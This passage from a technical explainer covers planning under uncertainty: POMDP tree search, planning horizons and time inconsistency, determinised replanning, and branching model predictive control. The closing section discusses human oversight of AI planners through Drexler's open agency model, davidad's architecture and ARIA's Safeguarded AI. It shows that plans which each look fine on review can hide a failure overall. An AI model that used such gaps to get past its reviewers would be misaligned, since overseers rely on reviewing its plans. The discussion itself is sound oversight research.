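| Pocman: move at random | −73 | 285 | 202 |
| Pocman: chase or flee from ghosts it detects | 81 | 316 | 318 |
| Tag: always go north | −19.8 | −15.3 | −6.3 |
| Tag: act on the most likely state | −9.3 | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| Laser Tag: act on the most likely state | −10.0 | −9.8 | −9.8 |
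| Laser Tag: tag if together, otherwise wander | −19.8 | −8.8 | −8.6 |

Every default policy scored higher with search than without it. In Pocman, the choice of default policy changed the final score by more than 300 points, while DESPOT and POMCP differed by 24. Search with "always go north" as the default policy never scored as high as the simple chase-or-flee rule did without search. In Tag, a good upper bound fully compensated for the bad default policy.

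In the Laser Tag rows, oddly, the default policy that performed much better alone produced the worse planner. Ye and colleagues do not establish the cause. One likely reason is that most branches hold a single scenario, so the most likely state there is the true one. This makes the default policy look almost perfect inside the tree and leaves the search little to improve.

### When looking further makes things worse

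All of this assumes the model is right. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 1 now or set out for a reward of 3 that is ten steps away. Its model assumes a 98% chance of success at each step, which makes the expected value of the distant reward 3 × 0.98¹⁰ = 2.45. If the real chance is 85%, the expected value is only 3 × 0.85¹⁰ = 0.59. A planner with a five-step horizon never considers the distant reward, so it takes the reward of 1 and does better on average than a planner that looks ten steps ahead.

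Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved that this can happen generally when a planner estimates its model from data. They shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor used in planning, but still judged the resulting plan by the true one. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates their bound on the loss, which depends on the number of policies that could be optimal for some possible model. With a discount factor of zero, the only such policy, ties aside, is to take the largest immediate reward, and errors about where actions lead cannot affect it. As the discount factor rises, more policies become candidates, and the planner has more chances to pick one that merely suits the errors in its model. DESPOT's penalty on policy size addresses the same kind of overfitting,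 though there it comes from a small sample of futures rather than a faulty model.

Intermediate discount factors tend to do best, and the best one rises as the model improves. *POMRL* (2022) found the same when a learner carried over knowledge from related tasks, where either more data or a better starting estimate made a longer horizon worthwhile. With an accurate model, a shorter horizon can only lose value. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) shows that features of the rewards and the dynamics limit this loss.

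*HaM-World* (2026), which plans with a learned model, varied the planning horizon on four control tasks and found that the best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all of them. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at the usual setting of 6, and the return was 8.8% to 85.8% lower on three of the four tasks.

A model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how far it can plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of a learned model called LeWorldModel on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-horizon planning, possibly because a more accurate model makes the planner commit to near-maximal movements, which its cost function did not penalize until the end of the horizon. The versions also differed in how much history they used, and three versions are too few to separate the effect of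 history from that of accuracy. Changing the distance to the goal also moved the success rate between 12% and 54% across the three versions with one planning budget, and between 14% and 80% with another.

A designer can vary the horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes learning how quickly the model's errors accumulate around each state and planning further ahead only where they accumulate slowly.

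### The harvest that never comes

A planner with a perfect model and a perfect optimizer can still fail because its horizon moves. Suppose a crop can be harvested for money only once, and harvesting it on day t earns 2 − 2^(−t). The planner always considers three days, starting with today, and does not discount future earnings.

| Today | Harvest today | Harvest tomorrow | Harvest the day after | Plan |
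|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.500 | 1.750 | 1.875 | harvest on day 3 |
| Day 2 | 1.750 | 1.875 | 1.938 | harvest on day 4 |
| Day 3 | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.969 | harvest on day 5 |

Every plan schedules a harvest on its last day, but the planner never harvests. The value of the current plan rises towards 2 while the income stays at zero, so a reviewer who read only the plans would see steady improvement. Extending the window to a hundred days moves the planned harvest further off. A terminal set wouldn't help either, since every plan already ends with the crop harvested. The proof that a model predictive controller reaches its target relied on a penalty for every step spent away from the target, and waiting carries no penalty here.

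Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives a similar example, in which an agent receives (k − 1)/k if it first switches to a certain action in cycle k. With a horizon of two cycles, switching in the next cycle always looks better than switching now. Economists and decision theorists call this time inconsistency. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as an agent's failure to anticipate its own actions correctly, as when the plan made on day 1 assumes a harvest on day 3 that the day-3 planner will not carry out.

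*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if the relative weights it gives any two future dates never change as time passes. The three-day window breaks this rule because on day 1 it gives day 3 full weight and day 4 none, while on day 2 it gives both full weight. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, day 4 always counts for 95% as much as day 3. Strotz first proved in 1955 that this geometric weighting is the only consistent one among those that depend only on how far away a reward is.

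### Making later plans agree with earlier ones

The usual remedy is therefore geometric discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best day to harvest is day 3; with 0.999, it is day 8. In both cases the planner still harvests on the planned day when it arrives. A real planner has to limit its search depth, which brings back a little inconsistency, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss is small if the search is deep enough. In this example, looking even three days ahead is enough, because discounting makes further delay unattractive within that time.

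A fixed final date also works. If the season ends on day 30 and the window stops there, the planner harvests on day 30. But the designer has to know the date, and a very distant one can cause very long delays. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can earn l days of holiday with √l days of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is 10 days of work followed by 100 of holiday. As the lifetime grows without limit, the agent puts off the holiday forever.

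Hutter also considers weights tied to calendar dates, such as 1/k² for cycle k. An agent that uses them looks further ahead as it gets older and never contradicts its earlier plans. But it starts out very impatient and would harvest the crop on day 1 for 1.5.

If the designer must keep an inconsistent weighting, the planner can treat its later decisions as the moves of other players and predict them. Suppose the planners on days 3, 6, 9 and so on would harvest. The day-3 planner expects no harvest on days 4 or 5 and cannot count a harvest on day 6, so it harvests at once. The planners on days 1 and 2 are therefore right to wait for day 3. The same reasoning works for days 1, 4, 7 and for days 2, 5, 8, so there are three solutions with different payoffs. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to choose consistent weights from the start. A cruder fix is to keep the old plan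 unless a new one beats it by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the planner would keep its first plan and harvest on day 3.

How often this inconsistency occurs in practice depends on the rewards. Chess programs have used moving horizons for decades, and Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare there because few games reward endless delay. Inconsistency is easy to produce deliberately. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) made a simulated planning agent procrastinate by giving it hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly.

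### Longer plans from ready-made paths

Some tasks need a long horizon, even though long horizons are hard to plan over. A robot may have to make a long detour past a landmark to find out where it is, and a short search would miss the benefit. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Fast and Far* that existing online POMDP planners tend to do badly beyond about 15 steps. With four actions to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 steps.

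Their planner, ROP-RAS3, searches over macro-actions, which are whole sequences of actions treated as one choice. It makes them while it plans:

1. Draw a possible state from the current belief.
2. Choose a target, such as the goal or a place where the robot can get its bearings.
3. Compute a collision-free path between them, as if nothing were uncertain.
4. Add the path to the belief tree as a macro-action and simulate it with the uncertainty included.

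Replanning during operation is feasible because VAMP, a recent motion planner, checks many robot positions in parallel and finds tens of thousands of paths per second.

ROP-RAS3 also changes how values move up the tree. Bellman's equation takes the maximum over all actions, so a planner has to try each one. ROP-RAS3 instead penalizes departures from a reference policy, here the rule that generates the paths. The best value then has an exact formula, (1/η) × ln of the average of e^(ηQ), where Q is the value of a sampled macro-action and η sets how weak the penalty is. If the reference policy is equally likely to pick either of two macro-actions, worth 10 and 0, and η is 0.2 as in the experiments, the formula gives 7.2. A maximum would give 10 and a plain average 5. The planner can estimate this value from any number of sampled macro-actions, but the penalty changes the problem slightly, so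 the best policy for the new problem may not be the best for the original one.

Liang and colleagues ran seven simulated tasks, 30 times each. They compared ROP-RAS3 with POMCP using the same source of macro-actions, and with a robot that followed the generated paths without searching a belief tree. In most tasks, each method was run with two rules for choosing targets, and the table gives the better success rate.

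| Task | ROP-RAS3 | POMCP with macro-actions | Paths without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a lit strip, then the goal | 97% | 80% | 76% |
| Cross a maze with few landmarks | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Fly among 100 obstacles | 67% | 13% | 30% |
| Catch a moving target with four drones | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| Arm: find a light, then the goal | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Arm: scan a cluttered table | 80% | 27% | 0% |
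| Arm: retrieve a can from a packed shelf | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The claim of up to 3,000 lookahead steps comes from the shelf task, although the paper's results table lists a planning horizon of 1,500. Each step is a small arm movement, and each macro-action was an entire path, so the search was only a few choices deep. Each round of planning took about nine seconds. The planner succeeded in 70% of 30 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 51% to 85%, still far above the alternatives.

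The planner relied heavily on people to specify which targets were worth visiting. On the shelf task, a rule that favoured gathering information when the robot was uncertain succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 23% for a rule that chose among the same kinds of target without regard to the belief. In the maze, choosing targets completely at random lowered the success rate to 13%, even with three times as long to plan. With a fixed time limit, performance fell when the search tree was too shallow, and also when it was too deep, since a deeper tree leaves fewer simulations for each estimate. Liang and colleagues suggest a depth close to the number of steps the task would take without uncertainty.

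### More simulations in the same time

VOPP, a planner by Hoerger and colleagues, speeds up search by running it on a graphics card. POMCP is hard to run in parallel because each simulation chooses actions using visit counts that earlier simulations have just updated. VOPP instead draws actions at random, favoring those that look better, and updates the values with a formula like the one in ROP-RAS3. Tens of thousands of simulations can therefore move through the tree in parallel. After each round, VOPP updates all the values and lets the next round go one level deeper.

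The planner most comparable to VOPP is HyP-DESPOT, which also uses a graphics card. In a task where two robots collect rocks, VOPP scored 50.0 with 0.05 seconds per step, while HyP-DESPOT scored 47.9 with 1 second. VOPP also handled a version with 3,025 joint actions, on which the available implementations of the other planners crashed. In a third task, a simulated robot crossed a hall of 300 people, who were either curious and moved towards it or shy and moved away. The robot reached the far side in all 250 trials. It averaged 0.8 collisions with people per crossing when everyone was curious and none when everyone was shy.

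Search depth grows much more slowly than planner speed. In the smaller rock-collecting task, each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 5,625 (625 joint actions times 9 observations), so a twentyfold speedup would let an exhaustive search look only about a third of a step further ahead. Faster hardware mostly improves a planner's estimates at the depths it can already reach, while macro-actions let it look further ahead with the same number of choices.

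## When replanning does worse than a contingent plan

If a planner has a correct model and searches the belief tree to the end of the task each time it replans, the action it finds at each belief is as good as the one in an optimal contingent plan. With a correct model, replanning does worse only when the search leaves out part of the tree. POMCP and DESPOT leave out most of the tree but keep branches for different observations. Many other replanners drop those branches. They compute a single sequence of actions, follow it until something unexpected happens, and then compute another.

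According to Brafman and Shani (2014), the key component of a replanner is how it generates and solves a simpler problem. The planner cannot prepare for anything that the simpler problem omits.

### Four shortcuts

Four simplifications are common:

- Determinised replanning replaces each random action with one or more actions whose outcomes are certain. A classical planner, which looks for a sequence of actions from a known state to a goal, can then solve the problem.
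- Certainty-equivalent control replaces each uncertain quantity with a single estimate, usually its mean or its most likely value. A model predictive controller that trusts its state estimator does this.
- QMDP values each action as if the hidden state became visible immediately afterwards. It works out the best value from every state, assuming the agent can see the state, and averages these values over the belief.
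- Hindsight optimisation samples a number of possible futures, finds the best plan for each one separately, and averages the results for each first action.

Ye and colleagues point out that hindsight optimisation, unlike DESPOT, plans separately for each future as if that future were known in advance, so it computes an upper bound on the value of a POMDP.

### Two roads and a sign

An agent stands at a fork where one road gives a reward of +10 and the other gives −20. It considers each road equally likely to be the good one, and it cannot turn back after taking either. It can also take neither road and receive 0, or read a sign that shows which road is good, which reduces its total reward by 1.

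Taking either road without reading the sign has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. A full tree has a branch for each possible message on the sign, and the agent takes the correct road in each, so reading the sign first has an expected value of −1 + 10 = 9.

A determinised planner assumes which road is good and plans to take it. Under that assumption, reading the sign costs 1 and changes nothing, so the planner never reads it. It predicts a reward of 10 but, at even odds, gets −5 on average. A certainty-equivalent planner does the same by treating its best estimate as certain. Even if the agent is 90% sure of the left road, taking it without reading the sign is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, less than the 9 from reading first. Reading is the best choice until the agent is more than 96.7% sure.

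An agent using QMDP or hindsight optimisation reads the sign, which is correct, but for a faulty reason. Both methods calculate values as if the agent will know the good road after any action, so reading is worth 9 even if the sign is blank. With a blank sign, the agent learns nothing and its belief stays the same, so it keeps reading the sign forever, losing 1 each time.

| Planner | Informative sign | Blank sign |
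|---|---|---|
| Full tree | reads, then takes the good road: 9 | declines: 0 |
| Determinised or certainty-equivalent | takes a road: −5 | takes a road: −5 |
| QMDP or hindsight optimisation | reads, then takes the good road: 9 | reads forever |

If the agent could also wait for a step without penalty, QMDP and hindsight optimisation would value waiting at 10 and reading the sign at 9. An agent using either method would therefore wait forever and never read the sign, even though it could reveal the answer. More samples don't correct this, since every sampled future contains the same mistake.

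QMDP and hindsight optimisation differ when the uncertainty is about future chance events. Suppose an agent can pay a fee of 1 to enter a game in which it calls a coin before the toss, winning 10 if it is right and losing 20 if it is wrong. An agent using QMDP treats the toss as random and does not enter. An agent using hindsight optimisation plans as if it knew the toss in each sampled future, so it values entry at 9 and pays. Once inside, it has to call heads or tails as its first action, finds that each call is worth −5, and leaves.

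The result also depends on how the agent combines the futures. One version of hindsight optimisation finds the best plan for each future and chooses the most common first action. At the fork, half of these plans start with the left road, half with the right, and none with the sign, so the agent takes a road and averages −5.

### A simple replanner wins a competition

These failures would suggest that nobody should plan this way. In the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, a determinised replanner won. The problems had visible states and random outcomes, and most entrants used methods designed for Markov decision processes. The winner was FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe as a baseline with obvious shortcomings. It works as follows:

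1. For every random action, keep the most likely outcome and delete the others.
2. Give the resulting problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and get a sequence of actions.
3. Execute the sequence. If the state differs from the predicted one, call FF again from there.

Yoon and his co-authors later built a second version that keeps every outcome but turns each into a separate action. FF can then plan as if it could choose which outcome occurs. If driving has a small chance of a flat tyre, "drive without a flat" becomes an action that always works.

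Each planner had fifteen minutes per problem to make thirty attempts. The table gives the number of successes on some of the 2004 problems. The second version did not compete. Yoon and his co-authors ran it afterwards.

| Problem | FF-Replan as entered | All-outcomes version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive with possible flat tyres; help available for a fee | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Drive with possible flat tyres; no help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
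| Tower of Hanoi with a risky two-disk move | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Build a tower from blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Travel by actions that seldom finish on the first try | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The first two rows differ mainly in whether the driver can telephone for a spare tyre. In both, one route has spares along it and the other has none. With the telephone, a flat tyre on the route without spares only adds a fee, and FF-Replan always arrives. Without it, a flat tyre on that route ends the attempt, and FF-Replan arrives in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner always arrives. Nothing in FF-Replan's simplified problem favours the route with spares, because tyres never go flat in it.

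The failure in the last row has a different cause. Each attempt to finish an action will most likely do nothing. The original FF-Replan kept only that outcome, so it deleted every way of reaching the goal.

The all-outcomes version was not an official entry in the 2006 competition either, but in later tests it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine domains. Some of its solutions were very long. In one domain, where the agent must catch particular types of ball, its successful attempts took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for the official winner, although the two averages don't cover the same attempts.

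Yoon and colleagues conclude that most of the competition problems did not test planning under uncertainty very hard, and that classical planners are extremely fast. Many of the 2006 tyre problems did not require a careful choice of route, and in some of the others the replanner happened not to get a flat. They suggest that organisers run a replanner on proposed problems and make sure that it does badly on some of them.

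### When the probabilities matter

Little and Thiébaux replied in 2007 by asking which problems punish a planner for discarding probabilities. They called such problems probabilistically interesting. Their conditions, which treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, sets out informally, are:

- The start and the goal are connected by more than one path.
- Where two paths diverge, the agent's choice affects which one it follows.
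- There is a dead end, a state from which no path leads to the goal, and the agent can make it less likely by choosing a different action at a point where both actions could still lead to the goal.

A block-stacking problem in which the agent sometimes drops a block does not meet the last condition, because the agent can always pick the block up again. A problem whose dead ends are unavoidable does not meet it either, because good planning would make no difference.

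In their smallest example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder put back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only each action's most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it, so the person survives 60% of the time instead of always. Keeping all the outcomes does not help if FF is looking for the shortest plan, because FF can then choose "climb down and survive" as an action.

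A third method gives each outcome a cost equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. The lowest-cost plan is then the one most likely to unfold exactly as written. Surviving the climb has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to call. But this method counts only one way of succeeding. Suppose one action leads straight to the goal half the time and otherwise to a dead end, while another leads to one of ten equally likely places, each with a certain path to the goal. The first plan has a cost of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and any single path through the second has a cost of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The planner therefore chooses the first action, which fails half the time, even though the second always leads to the goal.

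The conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, but even without dead ends, a replanner can take more steps on average than a contingent plan. Suppose a short route takes 10 steps but ends at a door that is locked half the time, and a long route takes 16 steps. An optimistic planner always tries the short route. If the door is locked, it walks back and takes the long route, for a total of 36 steps. It averages 23 steps, which is worse than always taking the long route. The best plan is to telephone first, which counts as one step, and then pick the route, for an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 14 steps.

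### The same contest twenty years later

Little and Thiébaux's argument influenced the design of later competition problems. Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner ran two newer replanners on these problems in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (2024). GurobiPlan replaces random quantities with their means and passes the result to a commercial optimiser, so it is a certainty-equivalent planner. JaxPlan also produces a single sequence of actions, but it adjusts that sequence to do well on average over sampled outcomes. They compared both with PROST, which won the competition in 2011 and 2014 and searches a tree much as POMCP does, but with visible states.

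A score of 1 in the table is the best average return any planner achieved on a problem, and 0 is the return from doing nothing or acting at random, whichever is better. Every planner had five seconds per decision.

| Domain | PROST (tree search) | GurobiPlan (means) | JaxPlan (samples, no branches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleTireworld | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Navigation | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| CooperativeRecon | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
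| AcademicAdvising | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Wildfire | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

TriangleTireworld (another problem about flat tyres) and Navigation both have avoidable dead ends, and tree search does far better on both. In AcademicAdvising, a student must pass certain courses, each with its own prerequisites. Gimelfarb and his co-authors suggest that it helps there to reason backwards from the required courses, which an optimiser can do but a forward search cannot. Those scores have a large uncertainty, about 0.3 either way. GurobiPlan's horizon was also tuned on each problem beforehand, while PROST ran with its 2014 settings.

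The Wildfire result shows that branches are not always worth the extra computation. Many fires spread at once and largely independently, so a tree of contingencies has to cover an enormous number of outcomes. Short-sighted plans that allow for random outcomes often work well there.

Hindsight optimisation falls between these approaches because it takes the probabilities into account but has no branches within a sampled future. In the roof example, the agent falls to its death in about 40% of the sampled futures if it climbs and in none if it calls, so it calls. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, report that it outperformed FF-Replan and several other probabilistic planners on many problems, and they also give examples where it goes wrong. These results don't conflict with the example of endlessly reading a blank sign, because competition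 states were visible. The planner had no hidden facts to treat as known, so it could be misled only by treating chance outcomes as known in advance.

### Assuming the best about hidden facts

Robot navigation has long used a similar optimistic assumption about hidden facts. A robot crossing unknown ground assumes that every square it has not seen is clear, plans the shortest path, and replans when it meets an obstacle. This works well if the robot can always turn back.

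Bonet and Geffner (2011), in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, worked out when such a method is certain to succeed. Their planner, usually known as K-Replanner, records separately whether the agent knows each fact to be true and whether it knows the fact to be false. The agent can take an action that requires a fact only if it knows that fact. The planner may assume what a sensor will report, but only after the plan has taken the agent to a place where the sensor works.

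This changes the outcome at the fork. Suppose the agent may enter a road only if it knows the road is good. The planner then produces a plan such as "go to the sign, assume that it says left, take the left road". The planner can choose which message to assume, but it cannot skip the sign. If the sign says right, the assumption fails before the agent has entered either road, and the agent replans.

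K-Replanner's guarantee has four conditions:

- Actions have definite effects, and sensors are always correct.
- Hidden facts may determine whether an action is allowed, but not what it does.
- The constraints that describe the initial uncertainty remain true whatever the agent does.
- A plan to the goal exists from every situation the agent can reach.

Whether the third condition holds depends partly on how the modeller writes the problem. "The key is in room 1, 2 or 3, or in the agent's hand" stays true however often the agent moves the key. If the modeller knows that the key doesn't start in room 1 and writes "room 2 or 3" instead, the statement becomes false once the agent carries the key to room 1, and the guarantee no longer applies.

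Every plan either reaches the goal or takes the agent to a sensor that reveals a hidden fact. Since the number of facts is finite and the agent never loses one it knows, it must eventually reach the goal. With 100 hidden yes-or-no facts, it needs at most 101 plans, whereas a contingent plan that checked all of them could have 2¹⁰⁰ branches, about 10³⁰. The planner's problem description grows only in proportion to the original, so Bonet and Geffner could use classical planners on larger problems than belief-search methods could handle, though each classical problem can still be hard.

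SDR ("Sample, Determinize, Replan"), described in Brafman and Shani's *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, takes a related approach. At each stage, it derives a classical problem from the original one and follows the resulting plan for as long as that is safe, meaning that the next action's requirements hold in every state the agent still considers possible. Sampling keeps the classical problem small, because the planner plans around a few possible states instead of all of them. The safety check catches a misleading sample only when an action's requirements fail in some possible state, so a permitted action can still lead to a dead end.

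Neither planner is suited to Tiger, where the sounds can be wrong. A guarantee of eventually reaching the goal is also weaker than a guarantee of reaching it in few steps. In the locked-door example, an agent that can turn back can try both routes, so the first guarantee holds even for the optimistic planner, which averages 23 steps.

### Looking for information early

The sign stood at the fork, where the agent could read it in a single action. If the sign is somewhere else, the agent has to make a detour to read it without knowing what it will find. Determinised planners never make a detour just to gain information. QMDP will not either if another action leads more efficiently to the same future, which it assumes will be certain.

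Tree search handles this, which is why POMCPOW did so much better than QMDP in the Light Dark problem. But the tree must be deep enough to include the detour, the observation and the better decision that follows. If the sign is ten steps away and the agent can move in four directions, there are over a million possible ten-move sequences. A sampling planner may abandon the detour before any simulation reaches the sign, as POMCP abandoned the bridge crossing.

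QMDP is good enough when information arrives regardless of the action taken. Eddy, Yel and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs*, used it to decide when a project manager should change an announced completion date. A new estimate comes in every week whatever the manager announces, so the manager never has to choose an action to get information. In 1,000 simulations at each of four project sizes, QMDP earned about as much reward as SARSOP, which, unlike QMDP, plans for future observations.

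### People who have to plan around the plan

Eddy and his co-authors studied how revising an announced plan affects the people who rely on it, which most planning models leave out. These people book staff, order materials and make promises of their own based on the plan, and a revision spoils some of this work. The James Webb Space Telescope had an announced launch date of 2007 but launched in 2021. An independent review found that a series of small changes to the announced schedule had knock-on effects on everyone else's planning.

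In the model, a mid-project revision has a 40% chance of delaying completion by one week and a 10% chance of delaying it by three, so each revision adds an average of 0.7 weeks. These figures are illustrative because the researchers could not find suitable records of real projects. A manager who always announced the most likely date, another use of certainty equivalence, changed the announcement more often than one who followed the QMDP or SARSOP policy. Those policies cut unnecessary changes by up to 75% without losing accuracy.

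A replanner can account for the disruption that changing its plans causes other people only if the state includes what the agent last announced and the reward includes a penalty for changing it. Otherwise it ignores its earlier announcements each time it replans, and will disrupt other people's arrangements for a tiny improvement. Even with those additions, the planner tells other people only what it currently intends to do. If they need to know what it will do if there is a delay, it has to plan that branch in advance and tell them.

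### Too little time to think

Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, list the drawbacks of replanning as processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. Their example is a rover with limited energy and a limited time window. If its wheels slip and it arrives late, it can replan, but there may no longer be time to use the instrument it needs. A contingent plan with a branch for running late could have dropped a less valuable task while there was still time to use the instrument.

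Processing power matters most when the world keeps changing during the search. The golf cart that used DESPOT travelled at most half a metre between decisions. A car using the same planner at 30 metres per second, a common motorway speed, would travel ten metres. A system that already has a branch for an event only has to look up the response. In the planning competitions, FF-Replan did less well on some large problems because FF took so long to produce each plan and FF-Replan reused nothing from the previous one. A little extra time does not solve the problem, though. Giving the 2024 planners five seconds instead of one hardly changed how often each came first.

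Mausam and colleagues also see drawbacks in the alternatives they list, calling conservative plans wasteful and conditional plans, which have branches, very difficult. At the fork, a conservative agent takes neither road and gives up the 9 it could have earned.

### Keeping a few branches

A planner can keep the branches that matter most and replan for everything else. The simplest such hybrid is policy rollout, which simulates each possible first action many times and uses a simple replanner as the default policy for later steps. It therefore compares alternative actions only at the first step.

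One step of lookahead is enough when the sign is at the fork. Reading an informative sign and then letting the determinised planner choose is worth 9, while reading a blank one is worth −1 − 5 = −6, so the agent doesn't read it. But if the sign is a step away, the planner simulates only the step towards it. The determinised planner then takes over without reading anything, and the detour looks worthless. Yoon, Fern and Givan put a prototype on top of FF-Replan and improved its results by a significant margin on the exploding blocks of the 2006 competition, where FF-Replan alone had succeeded in 52% of attempts.

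Control engineers have added branches to model predictive control (MPC) in several ways. Contingency MPC, for example, plans two trajectories at once, one for the expected case and one for a particular emergency. Both must begin with the same input, so the controller can apply it without knowing which case it is in.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend that may be icy. The bend has a radius of 50 metres, and the tyres allow a speed of 19.8 metres per second on dry road and 9.9 on ice. The car's sensors can detect ice only from 20 metres away, and the approach road is dry, so the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. An ordinary controller that plans for a dry bend reaches the 20-metre mark at 19.8. If it then detects ice, it can slow only to √(19.8² − 2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 12.3 before the bend, and the car skids. A controller that always plans for ice slows to 9.9 even when the bend is dry.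 Contingency MPC only has to be able to slow to 9.9 after detecting ice, so it can reach the mark at up to √(9.9² + 2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 18.4. This is 1.4 metres per second slower than the ordinary controller, but the car can still take the bend safely if it is icy. Recursive feasibility, the property that a legal plan always remains available, now covers the icy bend as well as the expected dry one.

Both trajectories have to share the same inputs until the sensors can tell the two cases apart. Without that rule, the car would brake early only in the icy case, as if the road condition were already known, which is hindsight optimisation again.

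Multi-stage MPC, from process control, builds a larger tree. It branches on a few typical values of each disturbance for the first steps, then holds the disturbance at its last value. With three values and a horizon of 20 steps, full branching would give 3²⁰ cases, about 3.5 billion, while branching for only two steps gives nine. The controller solves the problem again at the next step, so the early branches matter most. Branch MPC applies the same idea to other drivers, with one branch for each thing a driver might do, such as giving way or pulling out, weighted by its probability.

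All these controllers prepare only for events that an engineer has put into the tree. The car in the example has one branch for ice and one for a dry road, so if a cyclist has fallen on the bend, it has to replan with whatever distance it has left.

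## Judging the planning procedure part by part

Many proposals for keeping AI systems under human control rely on people approving a plan before the system carries it out. A receding-horizon planner can offer only its next action and a forecast of later ones, which it will revise after the next observation, so reviewers have no plan for the whole task to approve. They can instead examine the procedure that produces the actions.

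### Plans written out for approval

Eric Drexler's 2023 open agency model divides a large task among several AI systems. Some generate alternative plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and further systems carry it out within a set budget and schedule. The plans have to be intelligible because other systems must act on them, and reviewers can reject any plan that is poorly explained. Drexler has in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving or board games, where decisions come quickly.

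Drexler also proposes a replanning loop, but one that includes people. He expects the plan to change, so he wants the systems to carry it out in increments while people review and revise it as interim results arrive. The stakes of each step should be low enough that an occasional serious mistake is tolerable.

Whether people can keep up with a plan depends on how often it changes. A drug developer might revise a plan every few months, but the golf cart that used DESPOT planned three times a second.

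### What the forecasts leave out

Even a reviewer with unlimited time could approve every forecast and still miss the planner's overall behaviour. The planner with the three-day window never harvests its crop, although each plan it submits deserves approval on its own terms. The fault is in how the window moves between plans, which a reviewer can't see by looking at any single plan.

Forecasts can also make a planner look worse than it is. In the x + u system with unknown disturbances, a reviewer who required a final state between −2 and 2 would reject the planned sequence of inputs. The reviewer would therefore also reject the controller, even though it meets the requirement by measuring and replanning after each step.

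Keeping the old forecasts lets a reviewer compare them with what happened. By the end of day 5, the reviewer will have found three predicted harvests that did not occur. This test requires no knowledge of how the planner works, but it detects a fault only after the planner has acted on it, so it is better suited to managing crops than to driving cars.

### Reviewing the model and the specification

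David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed in December 2022 that people should mainly review what the planner works from. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he describes roughly these steps:

1. People build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, with help from AI systems, and keep it simple enough for human experts to understand. They also write down formally which outcomes they want and which they must avoid.
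2. A training process finds a policy that does well according to the model and those requirements.
3. A model checker, a program that works out whether a system can violate a requirement, calculates limits on how badly the policy could do.
4. Representatives of the people affected read reports on the policy and decide whether to use it.

Nobody has to read the policy itself, which may be a large neural network. AI systems may speed up the checker, but the checker's design must prevent them from affecting whether its answers are correct.

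Since no single model is certain to be right, davidad uses a set of models, and the policy has to be safe in all of them. Suppose the limit on the chance of a blackout is 1%, and three models put the chance under some policy at 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%. The policy fails because the third model's estimate is over the limit, even though the average is 0.83%.

A replanner can fit this scheme if the checker treats the entire loop as the policy. In a 2023 roadmap for a small version of the architecture, the AI Objectives Institute names receding-horizon planning as a possible method for decisions such as periodic funding rounds. People would optimise a policy for the whole horizon while knowing that they will replan at every decision.

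The scheme is demanding because people must be able to understand an adequate model, express safety in its terms, and check a capable policy against it. One critic, in the discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Ségerie and Kolly, 2023), found it implausible that the approach could deliver even a provably safe robot factory. davidad calls his hypotheses plausible and expects any failure to come to light before deployment.

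His ideas later became Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA. ARIA originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools, and to demonstrate safety guarantees in physical applications. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would concentrate on the tools because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has since reported that the applications will focus mainly on cybersecurity. The tools are meant to produce proof certificates, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Such a certificate would cover actions nobody has listed, but only as far as the world model is right.

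### Six parts to examine

Without such a proof, a reviewer can still examine a replanner's parts separately. Each calls for different evidence.
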